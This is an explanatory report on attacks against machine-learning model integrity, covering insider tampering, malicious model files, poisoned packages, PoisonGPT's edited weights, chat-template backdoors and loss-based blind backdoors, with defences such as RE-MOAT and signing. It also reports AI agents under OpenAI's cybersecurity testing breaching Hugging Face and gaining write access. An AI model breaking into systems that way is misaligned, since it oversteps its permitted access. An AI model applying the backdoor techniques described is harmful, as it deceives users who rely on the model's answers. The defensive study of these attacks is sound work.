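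Attackers with physical access to a server can also break its isolation. In 2025, the Battering RAM attack placed a device costing about $50 between the processor and its DDR4 memory. The device behaved normally while the computer started, then redirected memory accesses to locations the attacker controlled. This let the attacker read and write data protected by Intel's SGX and defeat attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP, so the attack threatened integrity as well as secrecy.

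TEE.fail, published later that year, worked on newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers recorded encrypted data travelling to and from memory and used it to recover attestation keys. They showed that stolen keys could also undermine attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel and AMD responded to these attacks by saying that their products are not designed to withstand this kind of physical access.

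Confidential computing can therefore still protect a model from other customers and from remote intruders, but the customer must trust whoever has physical access to the machines. Until the manufacturer revokes a stolen attestation key, a dishonest provider could run an altered model on other, unprotected hardware and use the key to present a valid signature for the model the customer expects.

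## Unauthorised changes by people with valid access

An employee can often change a model's predictions without exploiting any software flaw, because the server accepts their login and carries out the change. An intruder who escalates privileges has to find a bug first, whereas an insider can use the rights that come with their job, or rights that nobody revoked when their job changed.

Weak access control and weak change control both make unauthorised changes possible. Access control determines which accounts may read or change each part of a system, and it is weak when people hold rights they don't need. Change control covers the steps between proposing a change and putting it into use, such as review and approval, and it is weak when one person can skip them. Suppose 20 people can log in to the toy classifier's server and raise its threshold, but only two ever need to adjust it. The operator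 can fix the access control by removing that right from the other 18, but either of the remaining two can still alter the classifier's answers without anyone else's approval.

### The Grok prompt change

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly answers questions that users post on the social network X. According to an xAI statement quoted by Gizmodo, someone made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

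xAI published its explanation the next day. It said the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed the change and admitted that somebody had got around its existing review process for prompts. The company promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing its system prompts on GitHub, where, as IT-Online reports, the public could comment on every change.

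Whoever made the edit presumably wanted a particular answer on one topic, but the instruction affected replies on many others. Prompts are easy to write, but it is hard to limit their effects to one topic because those effects depend on how the model interprets the prompt. The changes to replies on other topics also exposed the edit. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, users might have taken the answers for the model's ordinary bias, and the edit could have lasted much longer.

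It is less obvious whether prediction integrity failed, because that depends on whether xAI had approved the new prompt. If it had, the replies would have been just as bad, but they would have been the intended output. Outsiders couldn't tell from the replies whether xAI had approved the prompt, so they had to rely on xAI's word.

xAI disclosed little that would help them check. It didn't identify the person who made the change, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. It described the instruction without quoting it, and it didn't explain how anyone had bypassed the review. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. If both explanations are true, xAI had nearly three months to close the gap and failed to. Grok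 also questioned the Holocaust's death toll around this time, and xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible when The Decoder reported it.

Outsiders can read the prompts xAI publishes and see when the published copy changes, but they can't confirm that xAI's servers are running that copy. If an employee bypassed review again, they might be able to change the live prompt without changing the published one.

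### The sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and confirmed this in October, after rumours had spread online. Its statement, quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project but hadn't affected commercial projects, online business or ByteDance's large models. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* reports that the company called rumours of losses in the millions of dollars and more than 8,000 affected GPUs "seriously exaggerated". Some readers of the statement thought ByteDance was playing down the damage, and one claimed the sabotage had gone on for months and wasted the team's research.

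According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), ByteDance told its staff in a notice on 5 November 2024 that the intern was unhappy with how his team shared out its resources, and that he had attacked the team's training tasks in June and July by writing and altering code. The intern was Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University. A ByteDance insider told the site that Tian had repeatedly denied the attack and blamed other interns.

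ByteDance then sued, seeking 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (Xu, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*, 2024). NDTV's report describes the target as training infrastructure for large language models, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's earlier statement that its large models weren't involved.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, one-sixteenth of the damages claimed, and to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026), which cites a ruling that Bloomberg reviewed. ByteDance's appeal was still pending on 13 October 2026, when 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) compared the two sides' accounts.

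IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* reports that Tian now admits he shut down another intern's program, which he says he did to free computing power for other researchers, and accepts that this was wrong. In a podcast, he said he had used GPT to write a program that made the other intern's program stop or stall, and that he had done this by hand on particular occasions. People involved in the events give a different account in a document they compiled. They say the interference disrupted two projects for four months: an intern's research project using roughly 100 GPUs and a video generator of strategic importance to ByteDance.

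According to the document, Tian also gave colleagues an existing open-source image generator to test in place of the model his own project had supposedly trained. If true, this would be substitution by an insider. 凤凰网 found that the three named witnesses had all been ByteDance interns. This supports the document's authenticity but doesn't show whose account is right.

None of these accounts shows that a finished model gave wrong predictions. Stopping a program affects the availability of training, while altering its code can damage integrity because the run may finish normally and produce a worse model. ByteDance's notice mentions altered code, but the only damage it describes is wasted resources.

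### Leaked tokens and forgotten logins

An outsider who steals a credential gets the same rights as its owner. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, issues tokens, which are long passwords that programs use to download or change files. Developers sometimes leave these tokens in code they publish. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes a search for such tokens by the security company Lasso, which found 1,681 valid ones. They gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

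Of the 1,681 tokens, 655 allowed changes to files, 77 of them to an organisation's files. Lasso had write access to the accounts behind Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, three well-known families of language models, and to 14 popular datasets. An attacker with the same access could have replaced a model with a copy containing a backdoor, and users would have downloaded it from the official source.

Write access alone does not show that anyone tampered with a model or dataset. Lasso confirmed its access to Meta's account by creating a test repository there, and Lanyado reports no altered model or dataset. Lanyado also does not report checking whether anyone else had used the tokens first, so earlier tampering remains possible. Many of the organisations revoked their tokens on the day they heard from Lasso.

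Credentials can also keep working after their owners think they have expired. Hugging Face had announced the retirement of an older type of token, but Lasso could still use those tokens to download private models until Hugging Face fixed the problem.

In September 2024, an engineer in Beijing used an old password, which still worked and gave him full administrator rights, to delete 89 terabytes of another department's files, including training material and models, according to the Hong Kong news outlet 星岛头条's *AI算法工程師做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). His company had told staff three times in mid-2024 to move their data off a group of servers because they would lose access to it. Staff noticed the deletion only after 17 hours. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed.

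The deletion halted the department's research but didn't corrupt any predictions. With the same login, he could presumably have altered a few training files instead. If nobody noticed the loss of 89 terabytes for 17 hours, a small edit could have gone undetected for much longer.

### Changed prompts and changed training

On a public service, a crude edit to the prompt is likely to attract complaints within hours, as it did with Grok. A narrow edit can act as a backdoor. For example, an instruction to recommend one company's product whenever a customer mentions a rival would have no effect on other conversations. The instruction would still be visible to anyone who read the prompt, unlike a backdoor in a model's weights, which nobody can find by reading them.

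The effects of tampering with training usually take longer to appear, because training can take weeks. Even then, the team may not suspect sabotage, because research models often turn out badly for ordinary reasons, such as a poor design or an accidental bug. A researcher would probably investigate those first.

The difference in repair is even larger. If the operator has kept the previous prompt, restoring it takes minutes and corrects all later answers, but not those that people have already read or acted on.

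To undo tampered training, engineers have to work out when the tampering began, return to a saved copy of the model from before that date and repeat all the training since. Suppose a team runs 100 GPUs continuously and discovers after 120 days that somebody altered its code on the first day. Repeating the work would take 288,000 GPU-hours. If the team can't date the tampering, it has to choose between trusting a copy that may be damaged and starting again.

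### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after a second authorised person agrees to it. Suppose each account that can edit a prompt has a 1% chance per year of being stolen or misused, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that enough accounts are stolen or misused within a year to make an unauthorised change.

| Accounts that can edit | One person is enough | Two people must agree |
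|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |

Removing unnecessary rights helps more than two-person approval does in this example, and the two work best together. The figures in the last column are too high if two dishonest employees would have to find each other and cooperate, and too low if one attacker can steal several passwords at once.

The software that deploys changes has to enforce the two-person review rule. xAI already had a review process, and somebody got around it. Operators also need to act quickly in an emergency, when a second reviewer may be unavailable. One solution is to let one person restore a previously approved prompt but require two people to approve any new wording.

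Review works better for prompts than for research code. A reviewer can read a changed paragraph in a minute, but training code is long, researchers may change it many times a day, and a malicious line can look like an ordinary mistake. Research teams would probably gain more from limiting what each account can do than from review. For example, an intern doesn't need permission to stop another intern's program. The team could require two-person approval only for code and data that several projects share.

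### Change logs and short-lived credentials

A change log records who changed something, when they did it and what was there before. The operator can use it to work out which answers to distrust and which version to restore, though it doesn't prevent bad changes. xAI gave the approximate time of the Grok edit, which suggests that it had some record of this kind. The log should be on a system that the people making changes can't edit, because otherwise an administrator could delete the evidence.

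The log needs to cover the code, data and settings of every training run. The team can then repeat a suspicious run from approved versions and compare the results. Repeating a run is expensive for a large model, and small differences in the results may come from ordinary rounding.

Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, and a program has to request new ones to continue. Many of the tokens Lasso found would have been useless if they had expired soon after their owners published them. Expiry would also have helped in the Beijing case if the company had stopped issuing new credentials for the old servers. It does little against current employees, who can get a new credential whenever they need one.

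Attackers also search published code automatically, so they may be able to use a token that is exposed for only an hour. Lanyado recommends that Hugging Face scan constantly for exposed tokens and either revoke them or warn their owners. GitHub already revoked its own tokens when they appeared in public code.

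## Model files that run code, and the sites that host them

Most developers download large models from sites such as Hugging Face rather than train them from scratch. In some file formats, loading a model runs code that its author put in the file. An attacker can therefore get into a company's systems without stealing an access token if someone there loads the attacker's model.

A downloaded model file may run code that takes over the computer, or it may load normally but contain the wrong weights or settings. A tool that looks for hostile code can catch the first problem, but it won't detect wrong values in a file that contains only numbers.

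### Why loading a file can run a program

A running program keeps a model in memory as a collection of objects, such as lists of weights and the layers that use them. Serialisation turns these objects into a sequence of bytes for storage, and deserialisation rebuilds them from the file. Plain numbers are easy to rebuild, so a file for the toy classifier only has to contain 2, −1 and −0.5 in an agreed order. More complicated objects may need a particular function to rebuild them, so Python's pickle format stores a series of instructions, some of which make Python call a function named in the file.

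A pickle file can name functions for Python to call when it loads the file. Normally these functions build parts of the model, but an attacker can name one that starts another program before the user makes any predictions. Pickle is designed to work this way, and its documentation warns against loading untrusted files. *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024), a report by the software-security company JFrog, argues that this behaviour needs no CVE because there is nothing to fix.

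A file's extension doesn't always show whether it contains a pickle. HiddenLayer's *Security Advisory* lists flaws that the AI-security company has found. One flaw meant that TensorFlow Probability could run pickled code from inside an HDF5 file, a general format for scientific data. A function in Amazon's SageMaker tools accepted pickles inside files of numerical arrays by default.

Code that runs when a model file is loaded has the same permissions as the person who loaded the file. The code can alter other models on the computer even if the file's own model is accurate. JFrog adds that data scientists often keep login details for their company's model registry, the central store of its models. An attacker who takes over one laptop could use those details to plant backdoors in the stored models.

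### Eight flaws in Keras and PyTorch

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, examined flaws that let a malicious model file harm the computer that uses it. They selected eight flaws in two popular frameworks from the CVE catalogue, seven in Keras and one in PyTorch. For each flaw, they tried to build the same four attacks: planting a Python file that replaces a popular library, sending a private file to a remote server, revealing the computer's network address, and setting up a remote login.

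| Flaw | Framework | When it acts | Attacks the flaw allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3660 | Keras | Loading | All four |
| CVE-2025-1550 | Keras | Loading | All four |
| CVE-2025-8747 | Keras | Loading | Part of the remote login |
| CVE-2025-9905 | Keras | Loading | All four |
| CVE-2025-9906 | Keras | Loading | All four |
| CVE-2025-12058 | Keras | Loading | Part of the file theft |
| CVE-2025-49655 | Keras | Loading | All four |
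| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch | Inference | Part of the remote login |

Keras has a safe mode that is supposed to stop a file from running code. CVE-2025-1550 let files bypass it in the newer .keras format, which users had considered safe. CVE-2025-9906 let a file turn off safe mode while being loaded. HiddenLayer reported CVE-2025-49655 in a Keras component that holds PyTorch layers and used pickle to load them.

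The PyTorch flaw takes effect only when somebody runs the model on an input, so a scanner that only loads the file would not detect the attack.

Of the four attacks, the planted library is probably the most serious threat to prediction integrity. Every program that later imported the library would run the attacker's version, which could return wrong numbers to any model on the machine. Digregorio and colleagues did not test this because their study covers attacks on the computer, not on predictions.

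### Attacks built from legitimate operations

A model can be malicious without exploiting a bug or containing its own code. TensorFlow stores a model as a graph of operations. Most do arithmetic, but some read or write files or use the network, which developers need for tasks such as loading data. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can combine official operations into a model that steals files or gives the attacker access to the computer when someone uses it to make a prediction. Their technique, TensorAbuse, is hard to patch because removing the operations would break legitimate models.

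Digregorio and colleagues found a related problem in a Keras component called TFSMLayer, which loads a second model, stored in TensorFlow's format outside the main file. Safe mode didn't restrict what the second model could do. The Keras team confirmed the problem and said it already knew about it.

### Watching what a model does to the computer

Digregorio and colleagues built a detector, RE-MOAT, that looks for an attack's effects rather than how the attack is written. Whenever a program opens a file, contacts another computer or starts a new process, it has to send the operating system a request, known as a system call. Models that use the same framework make nearly the same system calls, because most of the code that runs is the framework's, whereas two word processors may make very different ones. A model loaded from a local file has no obvious reason to contact a remote server.

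The team ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and recorded what each did during loading or inference. They checked each kind of action by hand and put the legitimate ones on a list of permitted actions, with a separate list for each combination of framework and stage. Each list has between 4 and 21 entries. RE-MOAT reports any action that isn't on the relevant list.

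RE-MOAT detected all 31 test attacks, including the four published TensorAbuse examples. The team finished the lists before testing any attacks and wrote no rules for particular flaws, so the result is reasonable evidence that RE-MOAT can catch new attacks. However, the team also prepared 27 of the 31 attacks, and a determined attacker might try harder to hide. Some malware behaves normally when it detects monitoring, and RE-MOAT has no defence against this.

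The team then collected 88,789 model files from Hugging Face repositories updated in 2025. They excluded files that needed extra libraries to run and tested the remaining 77,974. RE-MOAT flagged 23, or about one in 3,400, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. Nobody inspected the other 77,951 by hand, so the number of malicious files that RE-MOAT missed is unknown. The test only loaded the files, so it would have missed malicious code that runs only when a model receives its first input.

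The team measured misses on 334 pickle-based models that earlier researchers had labelled harmless or malicious. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled 21 of the malicious ones as harmless. The table gives the results with both sets of labels.

| Tool | False alarms, earlier labels (254 harmless) | Misses, earlier labels (80 malicious) | False alarms, new labels (275 harmless) | Misses, new labels (59 malicious) |
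|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 | 7 | 35 | 5 |
| ModelTracer | 1 | 38 | 1 | 17 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 96 | 0 | 117 | 0 |
| PickleBall | 52 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Fickling | 96 | 0 | 117 | 0 |
| RE-MOAT | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

RE-MOAT's perfect score therefore depends on the new labels. With the earlier labels, it missed 26.2% of the malicious files. The relabelling is mostly fair, since 18 of the 21 files only printed a message or did something similar. It is less convincing for a file that contained compiled malicious code but didn't run it, because most users would probably want a warning about that.

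RE-MOAT would not detect a model with altered weights, because the altered model makes the same system calls as the correct one. It might also miss code that changes another model inside the same program, since a program can usually change its own memory without making a system call.

### Flaws in "safe" formats

PyTorch's weights-only mode accepts only the instructions in a pickle file that are needed to rebuild data. PyTorch made it the default in January 2025, a month after JFrog showed that a malicious model loaded in this mode could still overwrite other files on the computer when somebody ran it. The attacker could write only pickle files, but many stored models are pickle files, so in principle the attacker could replace a good model with a bad one.

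JFrog found a similar flaw in MLeap, a library for moving models between platforms. MLeap unpacked compressed TensorFlow models without checking where each file would go, so a malicious archive could write files outside the intended folder and overwrite existing files there.

JFrog concludes that people should never load untrusted models, even in formats that seem safe, and names safetensors as an example. Safetensors is a Hugging Face format that stores weights without any instructions. Neither of the two flaws involved a safetensors file, though. The flaws are good evidence that restricted modes and unpacking code can fail, but weaker evidence against a format that gives a library much less to interpret.

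### A working model with one false fact

A model loaded from a file that contains only weights can still give answers chosen by an attacker. In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with a model called PoisonGPT. Its researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

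They used rank-one model editing, a method that other researchers had published in 2022 to study where language models store facts. A layer of the model multiplies an input pattern k by a matrix of weights W to get an output. To make the layer produce a new output v for that pattern, a simplified version of the method replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The new weights turn k into v exactly and leave the output unchanged for any pattern at right angles to k. In the toy classifier, the weights (2, −1) give the pattern (1, 1) a total of 1 before the bias. Changing the weights to (1.5, −1.5) lowers that total to 0, which switches the final answer from "yes" to "no". The pattern (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1), has a total of 3 with either set of weights. The full method also adjusts the change to disturb patterns common in ordinary text as little as possible.

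PoisonGPT still answered other questions normally. Mithril compared it with the original model on ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise hateful language, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. This small difference isn't surprising, because ToxiGen doesn't cover space travel. One question about the Moon landing would have exposed the edit, but a user who doesn't know which fact an attacker has changed can't check every fact.

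PoisonGPT was a targeted misprediction rather than a backdoor, because anyone who asked the ordinary question got the false answer. Mithril had a commercial reason to publicise the danger, since it was developing a product to prove where models came from. The experiment is still convincing on its main point, that a benchmark score can't show a model is unedited.

### Altered chat templates

An attacker can also change the settings that come with the weights instead of the weights themselves. A language model receives a conversation as one piece of text, with markers that separate the user's words from the system prompt and earlier replies. A short program called a chat template assembles this text. Developers usually distribute it with the model, and the inference server runs it on every request.

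Because the template handles the whole conversation, an attacker can alter it so that it adds a hidden instruction whenever the user's text contains a trigger. In 2025, the security company Pillar Security described this attack on GGUF files, which store the weights and the template together. Volunteers often convert popular models to GGUF and upload the converted copies, so users may get the template from someone other than the model's developer.

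*Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (2026) tested altered chat templates on 18 models and four inference engines. When the trigger was present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another test, altered templates made the models include attacker-chosen web addresses more than 80% of the time. Performance on ordinary inputs did not measurably drop, and Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag the files.

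This kind of backdoor takes far fewer resources to create than one in the weights because it requires no training. The attacker has less precise control over the answer, since the backdoor depends on the model following the hidden instruction. Like an edited system prompt, it is also easier to find and undo. A user can compare the template line by line with the original developer's version and replace it, whereas PoisonGPT's users would have had to download new weights.

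### The 2026 Hugging Face breach

An attacker who can change files on a hosting site can tamper with a model under its real name instead of uploading one under a misspelled name. The exposed tokens that Lasso found in 2023 allowed such changes in individual accounts, but in July 2026, intruders reached Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the intruders were AI models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills.

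Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host on the site. It made a stronger claim about its own published packages and container images, which it said it had verified as clean. The disclosure doesn't explain how the company checked the hosted models.

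Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents had reached an internal database, production systems and a small number of source-code repositories, and had obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised code change, container image or package that had shipped to users, and no writes to the database from the machines it examined. Dubach warns that these findings don't mean the agents were unable to write.

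Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the security tests they were taking. No other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. OpenAI believes its agents were looking for solutions to those tests, which would have given them little reason to alter anyone's model.

Outside researchers also examined the incident, but their work doesn't establish whether hosted models were tampered with. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together. The conclusion that hosted models were unchanged therefore rests mainly on Hugging Face's own investigation, for which it hired outside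 forensic specialists.

The breach probably didn't alter any public model. Anyone who needs more certainty about a file can compare its checksum with that of a copy downloaded before 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

### File scanners

Hugging Face scans files when users upload them. Most of its scanners look for known signs of an attack without running the file, which is quick but misses new attacks. After CVE-2025-1550 was disclosed, Hugging Face added rules from one security company to detect the flaw. According to Digregorio and colleagues, other scanners on the site still missed it weeks later.

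Running the file under observation, as RE-MOAT does, adds only a few seconds of processing on a laptop. It works best alongside ordinary scanning, which can reject known attacks with little computation. The machine that runs the files needs to be isolated, because they may be malicious.

False alarms matter because people tend to disable a tool that blocks their work. With the earlier labels, PyTorch's weights-only mode rejected 96 of 254 harmless files, or 38%. Digregorio and colleagues point out that the mode was largely working as designed, since it accepts only weights and many of those files contained a complete model. But a user who needs one of the files may still turn the protection off.

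### Weights-only formats

A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, shape, number format and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file contains the weights. The format cannot specify a function to call, so a library that follows it runs no code from the file. The library can still contain bugs, including the memory flaws that affect other parsers of model files.

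A usable model needs code as well as weights. The code arranges the layers, prepares the input and, for a language model, applies the chat template. Digregorio and colleagues describe this reliance on code as shifting trust to other components. If a model has an unusual design, the instructions on its page may include running the developer's own Python code, which can do anything a malicious pickle can.

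A developer who needs a model that exists only as a pickle can open it on an isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors and delete the original. The conversion removes any hidden code, but it would preserve PoisonGPT's false answer, which comes from the weights.

### Cryptographic signatures

To sign a model, the publisher computes a checksum for each file and signs the list of checksums with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the key's owner signed the list, then recompute the checksums to check that the files haven't changed. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in 2025. Publishers who use it with the signing service Sigstore don't have to guard a permanent secret key, because Sigstore ties each signature to an online identity, such as an email address, and records it in a public log.

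Signatures would help users detect a replaced model after a breach like Hugging Face's. An intruder who can write to the site can replace a model and its displayed checksum, but can't produce the publisher's signature without the publisher's key or login. This works only if users check the signature and know whose it should be. PoisonGPT could have had a valid signature from EleuterAI, and a user who didn't notice the missing "h" would have accepted it.

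The signature must also cover every file that affects the model's answers. If a publisher signs only the weights, an attacker can change a separate chat template without invalidating the signature. Old signatures usually remain valid, so a hosting site could supply an outdated model with a known fault unless the user also checks the version.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between an attacker who compromises a model during download and a provider who plants a backdoor in it. Checking the model's signature detects the attacker's change but not the provider's, because the provider signs the model after adding the backdoor. An honest publisher unaware that someone had tampered with the training would also sign the altered weights.

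## Compromised packages, training code and data sources

An honest developer who trains a model on their own machines and signs it still depends on code and data from strangers. Programmers share code in packages. The packages a program needs to run are its dependencies, and these often have dependencies of their own. An attacker who replaces any of these packages may be able to run code inside the training program and change the data, the arithmetic or the weights.

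### From an author to a training run

Suppose a programmer writes a small library that calculates how wrong a model's answers are, and a company uses it to train the toy classifier. The programmer keeps the source code in a public repository. An automated build system turns the code into a package and uploads it to an index, usually the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python. The company's installer looks up the library's name, picks a version and downloads it, and the training program runs it thousands of times.

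An attacker can interfere at each stage. They can get a malicious change into the repository, where anyone can read it, or tamper with the build system so that the package contains code the repository doesn't. They can steal the token that authorises uploads and publish a package with it. They can publish an unrelated package under a name that makes the installer select it over the intended one. The company's own code stays the same in all of these cases, so reviewing it would not reveal the attack.

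### Three compromised packages

PyTorch publishes stable versions and an experimental nightly version. In December 2022, the nightly version depended on torchtriton, a package that PyTorch hosted on its own index. It contained Triton, a compiler for GPU programs unrelated to NVIDIA's inference server of the same name. Somebody uploaded a different package with the same name, torchtriton, to PyPI. According to PyTorch, the installer gave PyPI priority over PyTorch's index, so people who installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the counterfeit package.

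The impostor package uploaded the user's name, login keys, up to 1,000 files from the home folder and the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords. It did this only if a program loaded Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. Wiz (2022) reports that the impostor's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

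The attack on Ultralytics in December 2024 came in two waves. Ultralytics develops YOLO, a popular family of models that find objects in pictures. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the first two malicious versions to the project's own build system, where the attacker had tampered with the build cache. Ultralytics then released a clean version, and its founder, Glenn Jocher, said this had resolved the problem, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. Two days later, the attacker published two more malicious versions using an old upload token that nobody had revoked.

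OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes code that downloaded and ran a cryptocurrency miner when a program created a YOLO model. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found that the third malicious version of the package sent the attacker the computer's environment variables and a list of files. The first 100 messages from Linux machines arrived within 43 seconds. The fourth version installed a miner again. Schulz and colleagues concluded that the attacker had edited only Python code and that some users' reports of malicious YOLO model files were false alarms.

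LiteLLM gives programs a single way to use language models from many companies. An organisation can also run it as a gateway that handles all its prompts and replies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a program that collected login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and sent them to a web address that LiteLLM did not own. Schneier on Security's *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026) notes that the second version included a file that ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program never loaded LiteLLM.

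The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that LiteLLM's build system did not specify which version of Trivy to use, so it ran a compromised one. The build system also held LiteLLM's permanent upload tokens, which the compromised scanner could read.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's longer period is more plausible. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, so there would have been fewer than 80,000 malicious downloads in 40 minutes even if every installation fetched a malicious version.

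| Package | How the attacker replaced it | What the malicious code did | Reported change to predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Same name on an index the installer preferred | Stole files, keys and settings | None |
| Ultralytics, 2024, first wave | Tampering with the build system | Mined cryptocurrency | None |
| Ultralytics, 2024, second wave | Old upload token | Stole settings, then mined cryptocurrency | None |
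| LiteLLM, 2026 | Upload token exposed by a compromised scanner | Stole passwords and keys | None |

All three incidents gave attackers access to machines that people use for machine learning, but none of the maintainers reported an altered weight, dataset or answer. Harm to confidentiality and theft of computing power are well documented, but harm to prediction integrity is not. OSV rates the Ultralytics attack's effect on integrity as high, but the only effect it describes is mining.

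The malicious code was well placed to tamper with models too. In Ultralytics, it ran while a program built a model, and in LiteLLM it was in the gateway that passes on prompts and replies. The false torchtriton replaced a compiler, so it could have altered a model's arithmetic. The attackers presumably preferred credentials and cryptocurrency because they are easier to turn into money. Stolen credentials can also lead to later tampering if they allow changes to a model or dataset.

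Attacks on predictions may also be harder to notice. Some Ultralytics users learned that something was wrong when Google Colab banned them for suspected abuse. A package that changed a model's answer only when the input contained a trigger would need little extra computation and no contact with an outside server. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack.

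### Planting a backdoor through the loss calculation

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed how a compromised package could change predictions. The attacker alters only the code that calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong a model's answers are. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data, the running program or the finished model.

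The altered code calculates the ordinary loss as usual. It also copies some of the training examples, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's chosen labels and calculates a second loss for them. It then combines the two:

total loss = α₀ × ordinary loss + α₁ × backdoor loss.

If the ordinary loss is 0.2, the backdoor loss is 3 and both coefficients are 0.5, the total is 1.6. The rest of the training program is unchanged, so it adjusts the weights to reduce that total, and the model learns the attacker's task along with the real one.

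The attacker can't see whether the coefficients suit a particular model, so the code calculates suitable ones during training. In the number-reading experiment, this raised ordinary accuracy only from 94.5% with fixed, equal coefficients to 96.0%, and the backdoors worked well either way.

The table compares models trained with the original code to models trained with the altered code. The last two columns show how often the models gave the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger was present.

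| Task | Trigger | Attacker's answer | Normal accuracy, original code | Normal accuracy, altered code | Trigger success, original code | Trigger success, altered code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | Nine pixels | "Hen" | 65.3% | 65.3% | 0% | 99% |
| Recognising objects, existing model trained further | Nine pixels | "Hen" | 69.1% | 69.1% | 0% | 99% |
| Same | One pixel | "Hen" | 69.1% | 68.9% | 0% | 99% |
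| Same | A toy in the scene | "Hen" | 69.1% | 68.7% | 0% | 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | One of two pixel patterns | Sum or product of the digits | 95.8% | 96.0% | 10% (sum), 1% (product) | 95% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | Which of four people is present | 87.3% | 86.9% | 4% | 62% |
| Judging film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | "Positive" | 91.4% | 91.3% | 53% | 98% |

A backdoor can do more than force one fixed answer. If the number-reading model were used to read amounts on cheques, one trigger would turn 73 into 10 and the other would turn it into 21. The clean film-review model already called 53% of the triggered reviews positive, so the backdoor's effect is smaller than the result suggests. But the attacker doesn't have to be present when the model is in use, because anyone who mentions Ed Wood activates the backdoor. The attacker controls neither the training data nor the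 later input, although NIST describes backdoor attacks as requiring control of both.

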